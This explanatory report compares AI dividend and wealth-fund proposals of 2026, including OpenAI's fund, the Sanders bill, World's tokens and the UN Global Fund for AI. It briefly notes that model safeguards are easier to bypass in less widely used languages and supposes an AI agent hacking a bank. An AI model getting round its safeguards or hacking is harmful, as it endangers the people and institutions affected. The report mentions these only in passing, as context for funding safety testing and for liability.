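A dividend goes directly to individuals, like the share that Musk promised every American child. Most of the AI dividends that companies and politicians proposed in 2026 would go to the people of one country. A few projects aim to pay everyone alive, but none can make an AI company contribute.

| National proposal of 2026 | Source of the money | Legal force | Recipients | Status in early December 2026 |
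|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund (April) | Left for governments and AI companies to settle | None | Every citizen | A discussion paper |
| Senator Sanders's bill (June) | New shares equal to half of each large AI company | A compulsory tax, if Congress passes it | Everyone in the United States | Introduced in the Senate, with little chance of passing |
| OpenAI's talks with the Trump administration (reported in June and July) | Shares that companies give up, perhaps 5% | None without a signed agreement | The American public, by a method nobody has settled | No known agreement |
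| Britain's National AI Dividend Fund (August) | A share of the gains that public money, data or infrastructure helps create | None | The British public | One MP's suggestion |

### OpenAI's fund and Altman's earlier plan

A public wealth fund is a state-run fund that holds shares or other assets on behalf of citizens. OpenAI's version would invest in AI companies and in other firms that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens, according to the passage Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI did not say who should supply the first assets. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls all its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers to fund.

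Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's new industrial policy for the intelligence age is a policymercial* dismisses OpenAI's paper as advertising in the form of policy. That seems harsh on the proposed wealth fund, which has precedents in Norway and Alaska. But the paper committed OpenAI to nothing and left out the hardest part of the plan, which Sam Altman had once spelled out.

In a 2021 essay, "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman argued that AI would shift income from workers to the owners of companies and land, so governments should tax those two assets and make every citizen an owner. He proposed an American Equity Fund. Companies above a certain size would pay it 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. Every adult citizen would receive a yearly payment of money and shares.

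Altman put the value of American companies at about $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, and assumed that both would roughly double in ten years. With an allowance for the tax lowering those values, each of 250 million adults would get about $13,500 a year. The sum is large because the tax would cover every big company and land, not only AI. Ownership would shift slowly. If a company issued new shares worth 2.5% of its value every year, its original owners would still hold half of it after about 28 years.

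### Shares for the government

Altman offered the Trump administration shares in OpenAI in 2025, according to Semafor's *Inside Altman’s pitch on government AI stake*. The plan combined elements of Trump Accounts and the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. In June 2026 Trump said he would discuss the idea with the big AI companies. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that no legal mechanism existed for it.

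The Financial Times reported in July that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company and had proposed that its American rivals do the same. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026), and a person familiar with the talks told Axios that they were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). The talks may since have stalled. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, cites a Washington Sun report that Altman privately denied having such a plan. In an October interview with TIME, Trump said only "I might" about taking a stake.

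The administration has done similar deals before. Trump told Fortune (2026) that he had asked Intel's chief executive to give the country 10% of the chipmaker "for free". The government paid $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded to Intel in grants. An AI developer might give up shares for less, because the government can help or harm it so much. Reuters notes that in the weeks before the 5% story appeared, the administration had asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of a model and had ordered Anthropic to keep its most advanced models from foreign nationals. A company has motives besides generosity when it offers shares to a government whose officials decide when it may sell its product.

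At OpenAI's latest reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, 5% of the company would be worth $62.5 billion, or a one-time sum of about $180 for each American. If Anthropic also gave 5%, at Anthropic's early December value, the total would be roughly $500 each. People might never receive the money, however. The government could enforce a signed agreement against the companies, but citizens would have no claim on the government unless Congress gave them one. Vice President JD Vance said that Trump supported a public stake but preferred "pre-distribution" to cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Pre-distribution usually means giving people assets early instead of topping up their incomes later.

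### The Sanders bill

US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) on 18 June. It would make large AI companies pay a tax in shares. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more and give them to a fund in the Treasury, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains. This would halve existing owners' stakes. The bill requires the same split within every class of share, so the fund would also get half of any special voting shares, such as those that give Anthropic's founders their majority.

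The tax would cover any company, not only frontier developers, with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, chips and other computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that a company with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to split off its AI business. Only the separated AI company would owe the tax.

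Bernie Sanders's Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of 342 million people. But a dividend of that size would leave none of the annual payout for the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions.

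The bill would not guarantee the payment either. It authorises spending of up to 5% of the fund's average value, less running costs, but Congress would have to approve the money each year. Alaska's experience shows the risk. The state's Supreme Court held in 2017 that the dividend depends on a yearly vote by legislators, who have often paid less than the old formula would have. According to the bill, Alaskans received $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

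The fund would also be short of cash. Technology companies mostly reinvest their profits, and Cameron observes that a 5% payout is about ten times what their shares usually yield in dividends. A yield of 0.5% would bring in $35 billion, roughly $100 per American. To raise the rest, the fund could sell shares, which the bill allows but does not require. Cameron objects that the government cannot keep both the money and its influence over the companies for long. The conflict is real, but the government would lose influence slowly. If the fund sold 4.5% of its holding every year and the companies issued no new shares, its stake would fall from 50% to 25% in about 15 years. The fund could also use its votes to press for higher dividends, which would leave the companies with less to spend on computing power.

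If the companies lost value, the public's dividend would fall too, because the government would own half of them. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses, but this is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares.

Republicans control Congress, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses, and a senator would have to reintroduce it. The public is more supportive. In a Verasight poll of 1,690 American adults, described by Tilo (2026) in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, 69% favoured the transfer of shares, and 64% still did when the question mentioned Sanders.

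### The economic case against public stakes

Critics told The Center Square, a news service, that the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. Sanders can answer that the tax would be levied only once. A tax on value that already exists cannot discourage people from creating it, as long as they believe the government won't repeat the tax. The bill would also treat some companies that move abroad as if they were still American.

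But the bill would also tax later share issues, which makes the critics' case much stronger. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, half of it already in the fund, and it sells new shares to investors for $10 billion. It must give the fund an equal number of shares for free. If the $10 billion adds $10 billion to the company's value, the existing private owners lose $5 billion and the fund gains $5 billion. Those owners break even only if the investment adds $20 billion, so they would refuse a project that cost $10 billion and added $15 billion, unless the company could pay for it with debt or profits. Issuing shares to staff would trigger the same tax. Congress could fix the problem by exempting shares that a company sells for cash, but the fund's stake would then shrink with each sale, as the OpenAI Foundation's does.

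A government that owns a stake in an AI company also has to regulate it. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is quoted by Leddy as arguing that the government cannot stay neutral towards companies it also buys from, taxes, investigates and sometimes prosecutes. Axios, in *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, enough to give Washington a financial reason to help the company grow.

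Defenders of a government stake can reply that the government already profits when companies do. A 21% tax on corporate profits is in some ways like a non-voting 21% stake in every company. But the tax applies to every profitable company, while a stake gives the government a financial interest in particular ones. A stake in OpenAI would give officials a reason to favour it over a new rival that had not handed over shares. Having an independent manager hold non-voting shares would weaken this incentive, but voters who received a cheque each year might still punish a regulator who made it smaller.

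Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that this kind of protection is part of what the companies want, since OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to turn a profit and face Chinese competition. The Sanders bill would forbid the fund from rescuing a failing AI company, but the ban would cover only the fund's own money, and a later Congress could repeal it.

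American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, worries that one owner with seats on the boards of all the AI companies would weaken competition between them. This could be an advantage for people who, like Sanders, want the public to be able to slow AI down, because a half-owner of every leading developer could ask them all to adopt the same pace. But the bill bars the fund's commissioners from voting in ways that coordinate how rival companies compete, and an agreement on speed would probably break that rule. The commissioners could still press each board for stricter safety testing.

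Without such coordination, losing half their shares might not make private owners more cautious, because the 50% tax resembles the flat levy that failed to slow the race in Gan's model. Any slowing would have to come from the fund's votes and its board members, whom the bill allows to put public safety ahead of profit.

Another complaint is that AI shares are a poor basis for a national fund. Norway's fund, which Zuckerman cites as the best-known example, holds more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 per Norwegian, spread across thousands of companies worldwide. Norway set it up to become less dependent on oil, whereas a fund full of AI shares would make America more dependent on AI. OpenAI's plan for a diversified fund meets this objection better than the Sanders bill, although somebody would have to pay for the other assets.

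Economists also point out that Norway invested a surplus, while the United States would have to borrow to start a fund. That is true if the fund buys shares, but not if it receives them as a gift or a tax. However, a government in debt could sell the shares it receives to repay some of what it owes, so keeping them amounts to borrowing to invest in AI. That may be worth the risk to public money if the shares pay out when people lose their jobs.

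### What Britain could charge for

DeHaven also objects that Norway and Alaska invested revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled, and no government owns AI. Sanders would answer that the public helped write the text that AI companies used to build their models. The British proposal avoids this dispute by charging for things the state does control.

In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, calls for a National AI Dividend Fund. The fund would take a share of the gains when public capital, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help create private value. It would expand Britain's existing Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in AI companies.

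Electricity is the clearest example of something a government could trade for shares in a company. Another 315 British data-centre projects had applied for grid connections by July, according to the regulator, Ofgem, and some companies were receiving connection dates as late as 2033. An earlier date could be worth a lot of money. A government that helped provide one could ask for shares in return, under a contract that British courts would enforce. The company could still build elsewhere, so the government could not ask for more than the connection was worth.

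Byrne wants to share the money mainly to win public trust and so speed up the use of AI at work. In a King's College London poll from May, 65% of the public expected the economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% expected everyone to share them fairly. The proposal has no legal force so far. It would pay the British state more as companies built more data centres, and it is not meant to make companies hold back.

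Still, it may be the most useful model for countries without frontier developers. They cannot tax the shares of a company in San Francisco, but they can charge for their land, power and public data. A country with none of these to spare would earn nothing this way.

### World's tokens for everyone

Altman also helped start World, the largest attempt so far to pay people globally. The project began in 2019 as Worldcoin and gives its own digital currency to anyone who proves they are a unique human. A metal sphere called the Orb photographs each participant's irises and turns them into a code, so that nobody can sign up twice. The founders hoped to help people prove online that they were not machines, and eventually to show how AI might fund a basic income for everyone.

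A global dividend would need some kind of identity check. Roughly 800 million people have no official identity document, and a fund that could not recognise duplicates would soon be paying people who don't exist. World, which scans people one at a time, had enrolled about 17 million by late 2025. That is less than 2% of the billion it was aiming for and about 0.2% of humanity.

A typical early participant outside the United States received 25 tokens, worth around $50 when trading began in July 2023. Later participants received different amounts, partly in instalments. How much people gained depended mostly on when they sold. The token's price peaked at nearly $12 in March 2024, when 25 tokens were worth almost $300, and fell to about 50 cents by the end of 2025, when they were worth about $12.50.

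None of this money comes from AI profits. World creates the tokens, and they are worth whatever buyers will pay. World set the initial supply at 10 billion and reserved 7.5 billion for participants and others who help to run the network. The reserved amount is less than one token for each person alive, so at 50 cents a token, an equal share would be worth less than 50 cents.

Governments have also stopped World from operating in many places, mainly over its handling of biometric data:

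- Kenya suspended sign-ups in August 2023, and its High Court ruled in May 2025 that World had collected the data unlawfully and must delete it.
- Spain and Portugal ordered temporary halts in March 2024, and Hong Kong ordered World to stop that May.
- Brazil banned payments for iris scans in January 2025.
- Indonesia suspended World's registration in May 2025.
- Colombia, the Philippines and Thailand ordered it to stop in October and November 2025.

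Brazil's regulator reasoned that a payment could interfere with free consent, especially when the person needs the money. The same concern applies to any global dividend that relies on biometrics, because the people who need the money most are the least able to refuse the scan. A fund could reduce the problem by accepting other proof of identity. World's history also shows that a private scheme needs permission from each government whose people it would pay.

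Altman suggested a different kind of global dividend on a podcast in 2024, in which everyone might get a share of the computing power behind a future AI model and could use, sell or donate it. A developer could provide this without first earning a profit. But the developer would then control the dividend's value, since a share of an outdated model might be worth very little.

The Windfall Trust is a research organisation that has studied how a global safety net might work. It shares its name with one of the distributors that the 2020 Windfall Clause report outlined. It grew out of a Future of Life Institute project to support people who lose work to AI, wherever they live. Much of its work now consists of comparing policies, which it catalogues in a *Windfall Policy Atlas*. It has no windfall to distribute, and no company is known to have pledged it a share of future profits.

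### What it would cost to pay everyone

Five percent of a trillion-dollar company is worth $50 billion, enough for a single payment of $6.25 to each of eight billion people. Anthropic was worth close to $1 trillion earlier in 2026, according to Pollard and Grantham-Philips, so its 5% fund could have given each person about that much at that valuation. Bank and mobile-money fees would take a good part of such a small payment.

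A fund could instead keep the shares and pay out 5% of their value each year. The table compares possible sources of money for a global dividend, assuming a world population of eight billion and world output of $120 trillion.

| Source | Total | Amount per person |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of a trillion-dollar company, given away once | $50 billion | $6.25 once |
| The same shares, paying out 5% a year | $2.5 billion a year | 31 cents a year |
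| The Sanders fund's planned payout, shared worldwide | $350 billion a year | $44 a year |
| The same payout rate if the fund owned all of the companies | $700 billion a year | $88 a year |
| 1% of world output | $1.2 trillion a year | $150 a year |
| A dollar a day for everyone | $2.92 trillion a year | $365 a year |

A dollar a day would be more than half of the average income in Malawi but hardly noticeable in California. It would also cost far more than AI developers take in. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annual revenue would be about $67 billion, enough for eight days of payments. OpenAI's revenue is also in the tens of billions. Alphabet's pre-tax profit for 2025 would cover about 20 days.

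Only an enormous future windfall could supply the money. Under the 2020 report's schedule for the Windfall Clause, a single company would owe $2.92 trillion a year only when its annual profit reached about $13.5 trillion, or 11% of world output. A fund that paid out 5% of its assets each year would need $58 trillion to pay the same sum, about four times the combined value that Sanders's office implies for all the companies in the bill.

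Paying only the poorest would be much cheaper. About 800 million people live below the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, adjusted for local prices. Giving each of them a dollar a day would cost $292 billion a year, less than the Sanders fund's planned payout. But a fund would need to find out who is poor, and many governments have no reliable record of their citizens' incomes. A universal payment avoids this work, but most of the money goes to people who need it less.

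### Who can collect, and for whom

Congress can tax an American company without its consent, and the Treasury has the staff and the courts to collect. No global scheme has comparable power to tax or collect. But members of Congress answer to American voters, and every American proposal would pay only Americans.

National dividends fit badly with the reasons their sponsors give. Sanders's *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* argues from the collective knowledge of humanity that the wealth "must benefit humanity". The bill repeats that conclusion in its findings but directs the money to people in the United States, who make up about 4% of humanity. OpenAI's April paper similarly says that the solutions "must ultimately be global", as The Decoder reports, but its wealth fund would pay citizens through their own country's institutions.

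A defender of the bill could fairly argue for paying Americans first, because governments owe more to their own people and Americans will bear many of the job losses. That does not justify giving nothing to people elsewhere, whose writing also went into the models. No American proposal sets aside even a tenth of its payout for them. If a tenth of the Sanders payout went to the world's 800 million poorest people, each would receive about $44 a year, and the payment to each American would fall from about $1,020 to $920.

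In the 1990s, the philosopher Thomas Pogge proposed a Global Resources Dividend, under which each country would pay a small part of the value of the natural resources it used or sold, and the money would go to the world's poor. Pogge aimed to raise about 1% of world income, then roughly $300 billion a year. The same share today would be $1.2 trillion, or $1,500 for each person in extreme poverty.

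Pogge also proposed that if a country refused to pay, the others would put duties on its trade until they had raised the missing amount. This would require enough countries willing to act together, but not a world government. They could treat AI similarly by taxing what American and Chinese developers sell in their markets and passing the revenue to a common fund. It would be hard for each government not to keep the money for itself.

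They would also have to withstand pressure from the frontier states. Canada had a 3% tax on the digital revenue of large technology companies, most of them American, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June, and Canada dropped it two days later.

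## The United Nations' proposed Global Fund for AI

The United Nations (UN) cannot tax AI companies, so its proposed Global Fund for AI would depend on donations. The fund would pay for computing power, data and training in countries that are short of all three. Secretary-General António Guterres wants to raise $3 billion for it. As of early December 2026, no government or company was known to have pledged money.

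### A request for voluntary money

The proposal came from the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts Guterres appointed in 2023. They published their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. According to GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI*, the fund they recommended would collect public and private donations and spend them in countries with fewer resources, to "put a floor under the AI divide". The experts wanted countries in every region to be able to judge what AI could do for them, adapt models to local needs and join international projects. They also wanted companies and governments to give help in kind.

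In the same month, the UN's 193 members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, but did not create the fund. They asked Guterres to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the experts' advice into account, in a financing clause reproduced in the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. They hoped for more investment, particularly from companies and philanthropists.

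The word "voluntary" ruled out a levy before work began. Because governments had asked only for options, the UN could mark the task complete as soon as Guterres submitted a report.

### A minimum for every country

The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which Secretary-General Guterres submitted in July 2025, sorts countries into five tiers. Most tier 0 countries lack a national AI strategy and have unreliable electricity and internet connections, little usable data and very few specialists. Tier 1 countries are trying out AI in fields such as health and farming. Tier 2 countries have mid-sized computing centres and a growing private sector, and tier 3 countries use AI widely. Only tier 4 countries develop their own large models.

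The fund would start with tiers 0 and 1, where private investors expect too little return. Its aim would be to give each country a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", which has several parts:

- **Computing power:** a small local facility, supplemented by cloud services, with secure data storage and stable power and internet connections.
- **Data:** collections in local languages and on local subjects, such as crops or diseases.
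- **Models:** existing models, often open-source ones, that local developers can adapt without building their own.
- **Skills:** people who can adapt and use AI, and officials who understand it well enough to regulate it.
- **Planning:** a national AI strategy and a part in international cooperation.

A country with this minimum could test AI in its public services and contribute usefully to talks on international rules. Modest systems can already pay for themselves. Karim (2026) reports in *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* that AI tools that monitor fisheries in the Pacific state of Kiribati have helped recover about $2 million in fines for illegal fishing.

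Guterres did not specify how many chips or trained people the minimum involves. He expected its scale to be similar across countries, at least at first.

### A need without a price

Guterres also gave no estimate of what the minimum would cost, for one country or for all of them. He showed the need mainly by pointing to gaps. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

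Guterres assessed the existing supply of funding by surveying announcements. African leaders had resolved to create a $60 billion fund, and the European Union had launched €200 billion of AI investment. But several of the announcements had no clear source of money, and much of the money was for particular countries or regions. The UN counts 92 states as especially vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. Guterres found that even if the African fund reached every country on the continent, recent international offers might still miss 48 of the 92.

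Company money doesn't fill this gap. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) lists a $1.7 billion commitment from Microsoft in Indonesia, a large market, but $37 million from Google to support AI across all of Africa.

The only sum Guterres proposed for the fund in 2025 was an "initial commitment" of $1 billion to $3 billion. He thought it could move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years and help some of them towards tier 2. On 19 February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, he announced a target of $3 billion (UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026)). This matches the top of the 2025 range, which was meant to start work in some countries, and nobody has shown that it would be enough for all of them.

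Split equally among the 92 vulnerable states, $3 billion would be about $33 million each, or $8 million a year for four years. A server with eight advanced AI chips costs roughly half a million dollars, so a country could buy 20 for about $10 million and spend the rest of its share on staff, data and training.

The fund could not also pay for the electricity and internet connections that Guterres counts as part of the minimum. A third of humanity is still offline, and $3 billion is about $1.10 for each of them. Countries would also have to replace the servers after several years and keep retraining their people. Guterres acknowledged that skills need continuing investment, yet suggested that the fund could close once it had met its goals.

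In New Delhi, he pointed out that $3 billion was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. That is true of Alphabet, whose revenue was about $400 billion in 2025. The same amount would be about 4.5% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its pace in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic could meet the whole target with about 4% of the shares in its Public Benefit Fund, valued at the listing price. No frontier developer is required to contribute to the UN's fund.

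### Who would pay under each option

Guterres expected governments and foundations to provide most of the money and considered several ways to raise more. The table shows who would pay under each option and what would bind them to do so.

| Option | Who would pay | What would be binding |
|---|---|---|
| Core donations | Governments and foundations | Nothing, unless a donor signs an agreement |
| Share of digital transactions | Large technology platforms | Nothing |
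| Share of digital-asset transactions | Cryptocurrency exchanges and similar services | Nothing |
| Co-financing | Development banks, alongside the fund | The recipient's duty to repay any loan |
| AI development bonds | Governments, over many years | The governments' pledges |
| Debt swaps | Governments that have lent to poor countries | The borrower's promise to spend on AI |
| Investment in local companies | Donors and private investors | The terms of each investment |
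| Help in kind | Companies, universities and governments | Nothing |

The option closest to a windfall transfer is the contribution from technology platforms. A group of them would give between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of "relevant technology transactions", a phrase Guterres did not define. The group would need $6 trillion of transactions to raise $3 billion at the higher rate, or $30 trillion at the lower one.

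If contributions were based only on companies' own sales, the five largest American technology companies would have given between $200 million and $1 billion in 2025, on sales of roughly $2 trillion. At the higher rate, they could meet the target in three years. Anthropic would give between $7 million and $34 million a year at its recent pace of sales. Unlike payments under the Windfall Clause, these contributions would begin with the first sale, and their rate would not rise if a company became extremely profitable.

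Guterres took encouragement from two precedents, but both are compulsory. One is a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. France and several other governments imposed it by law. The other is the universal service fund, through which many countries make telephone companies help pay for connections in places that are unprofitable to serve.

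A technology company that is asked to donate can leave the giving to its rivals. The companies could avoid this problem by signing a contract that takes effect only once all of them have joined, like the pledge that Bova and colleagues modelled, but Guterres did not propose one.

Companies could also give computing credits or training. He suggested that they might provide services at cost or below market rates in exchange for access to new markets and skilled workers, with the UN matching each offer to a country that wanted it. This help is probably the easiest to obtain, because it suits the companies. allAfrica (2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a UN summit in November that AI needed to spread faster, especially in poorer countries. But a credit is worth less than its list price to a country that would not otherwise have bought the service. It may also leave a health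 ministry dependent on one supplier once the free period ends.

Bonds would rest on the firmest promises of any option, although the promises would come from governments, not companies. The model is a vaccine-funding scheme in which donor governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells bonds against those pledges, so the money is available at once. The scheme nearly doubled the funds of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, in its first five years.

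If governments pledged $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion in all, and investors wanted 4% interest, the bonds would raise about $2.2 billion immediately. The other $800 million would go on interest. Borrowing makes sense for vaccines because their protection can last a lifetime, but it makes less sense for AI chips, which would be obsolete long before donors finished paying for them. The bonds would suit buildings, power supplies and education better.

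In a debt swap, a government cancels part of what a poor country owes, and the country spends an equal sum on AI. A country that would have repaid in full loses nothing and gets computers or training for its money, but one that would have defaulted takes on a new expense. Guterres also considered using grants to attract private investors to local AI companies, but thought this would work mainly in countries that already had the minimum.

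### From Geneva to Bridgetown

In July 2026, governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Secretary-General Guterres said there that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in 2025, and that public spending on AI capacity in developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He promised to send the General Assembly recommendations for the fund "shortly". On 17 July, at a conference in Shanghai, he again said they would come soon (Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026)).

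There was no public sign of pledges to the Global Fund by early December. On 23 November, Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand to expect pledges and calls to action, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The summit called for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' AI capacity. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that several countries could share (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Neither allAfrica's nor Xinhua's account of the summit's results mentions any money for the Global Fund.

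Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will have to decide whether to pursue the fund. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the initiatives that the next Secretary-General should build on. A related project, a UN network that will share knowledge about AI, has attracted more support. More than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for it. Nominating a centre costs a government much less than giving to a fund, particularly if the centre already exists.

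The United States has no known position on the fund. In September, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)). His administration could support the fund without contradicting that speech, because the fund would pay for computers and training rather than control AI. A large American contribution still looks unlikely.

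China takes part in the UN network but has also built its own institution. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization began in July with 29 signatory countries. A government that can win goodwill by giving through its own organisation has less reason to give through the UN, where it would share the credit and the decisions.

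Developing countries want a say as well as money. The South Centre (2026), a research organisation set up by developing countries, argued in Geneva that governments must back their commitments with financing and measurable progress. At Bridgetown, Mottley wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. When an interviewer asked, she agreed that a frontier developer should have to pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank. Barbados could claim such a payment as a right, but it could only request a grant from the Global Fund.

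Donors can also fund other programmes. Whitehead (2026) reports in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* that the African Development Bank and the UN's own development agency are starting a separate one, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, in five countries.

### What voluntary appeals have raised

The UN already runs a small voluntary fund in this field. The Digital Cooperation Fund, which began in 2023, supports projects on AI governance, open-source software and digital public services such as identity and payment systems. Its donors had committed $8.6 million by March 2026, according to the fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). The 12 donors it lists are governments and philanthropic organisations, including Germany, Saudi Arabia and the Gates Foundation, and none is an AI company.

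The Global Fund's $3 billion target is about 350 times what the Digital Cooperation Fund has attracted. That fund has attracted a little under $4 million a year since its first donors made commitments in November 2023. At that rate, raising $3 billion would take about 800 years.

This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Digital Cooperation Fund has never sought billions; its funding goals for the next stage of three projects total $7.5 million. A voluntary fund can grow very large if governments care enough about its purpose. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, and Guterres used it as a model for linking grants to results. But donors to that fund could count the people it treated. Raising money for a national AI strategy is harder, and the Digital Cooperation Fund's record suggests that companies will not volunteer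 much.

If companies became the main donors, they might steer grants towards their own products. After comparing nine global funds, Velasco and colleagues recommend that no contributor hold more than 20% of the votes and that independent reviewers assess each proposal. They also advise asking donors for new money every three to five years, so that recipients can plan ahead. Guterres's design has independent reviewers and a steering committee that includes donors, UN agencies and recipients. He did not propose a limit on any one donor's votes or a schedule for raising more money. Without regular contributions, a country could train its engineers and then be unable to run the computers they need.

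### No restraint in return

Countries would have to meet some conditions to receive money. The fund might release grants only as countries reached agreed milestones, and Guterres expected their plans to respect human rights. But no recipient would have to promise restraint, such as never training a model above a certain size. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, trades benefits for restraint, as would some proposals for AI.

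The strongest reason to leave the fund unconditional is that its recipients have no frontier AI to give up. A country without dependable electricity will not soon train a model that rivals those of Anthropic or OpenAI. Even the full $3 billion is less than 0.5% of the value of the computing contracts Anthropic has signed, including optional amounts. A promise of restraint from such a country would therefore not make anyone safer.

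Much of what the fund would buy would also protect people outside the recipient countries. For example, attackers can route cyberattacks through a poorly defended country to reach targets elsewhere. Low-income countries have six teams that respond to computer security incidents, compared with 500 in high-income countries, according to World Bank figures that Gill cited before the Bridgetown summit.

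The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises evidence from the UN's scientific panel on AI that users can bypass models' safety protections more easily in some less widely used languages. People who speak those languages are well placed to find the weaknesses, so withholding money for testing until a government signed an agreement on restraint would leave the weaknesses in place for longer.

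The duty to share is also a reason not to attach conditions to the fund's help. If developers owe something to people whom they have put at risk without asking, those people should not have to make a concession to receive it. Conditions might also lead governments to turn to China's organisation for help, if they resented being told what they could build by countries that were racing to build it.

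One objection is that money given freely now cannot serve as an inducement later. Guterres's tiers also place frontier development at the top, so a fund that helps countries move up them could, in time, create more of the competitors that an agreement on restraint would have to include. But the scientific panel found that countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models, and has documented gains from specialised tools in health and farming. The UN could answer most of this objection by dropping frontier development as a goal, without asking any country to give up the right to pursue it.

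Spending $3 billion would also use up little of what frontier states could offer later. A government with a serious chance of building frontier AI would want far more than $33 million to give up that chance. It probably wouldn't qualify for the fund anyway, which is meant for the countries furthest behind in AI. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are spending heavily on AI, appear as donors in the Digital Cooperation Fund's accounts.

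## Company payments into benefit funds for flu viruses, genetic data and the seabed

The UN's proposed Global Fund for AI would ask companies for money but have nothing to withhold from those that refused. Three other schemes for sharing the gains from a common resource differ in what they can withhold and in how much they have raised. The World Health Organization (WHO) collects about $28 million a year from companies that make flu vaccines, medicines and tests. A fund for genetic data had received $7,085 by October 2026, 20 months after it opened. The law of the sea has provided for payments since 1994, but no state or mining company is known to have made one.

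### Flu viruses

A company normally needs a sample of a new flu strain to make a vaccine against it. WHO coordinates a network of laboratories in more than 100 countries that collect and study flu viruses and pass samples to vaccine makers. Poor countries used to supply samples without gaining any claim on the vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia, which had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, refused to share its samples without a legally binding agreement on benefits. WHO's members failed to settle the matter in 2009, according to *Attitudes towards transfers of human tissue samples across borders*. Developing countries wanted the contract for each transfer of samples to require benefits in return, and rich countries did not. In 2011 WHO's members adopted a compromise, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework.

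Under the framework, companies that use the network pay WHO a total of $28 million a year, about half of what the network cost to run in 2010. WHO finds the payers, as its *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* explains, by sending a yearly questionnaire to existing contributors, to companies and institutions that do flu research, and to everyone on its database of sample recipients. Each company's share depends on its sales of seasonal flu vaccine, according to *Balancing Innovation and Equity*, and the largest producers can owe millions of dollars. WHO and the industry were still negotiating the formula in October 2012, as IP-Watch's *At WHO, Pharma Suggests Payment Plan for Influenza Virus Use* (2012) reported.

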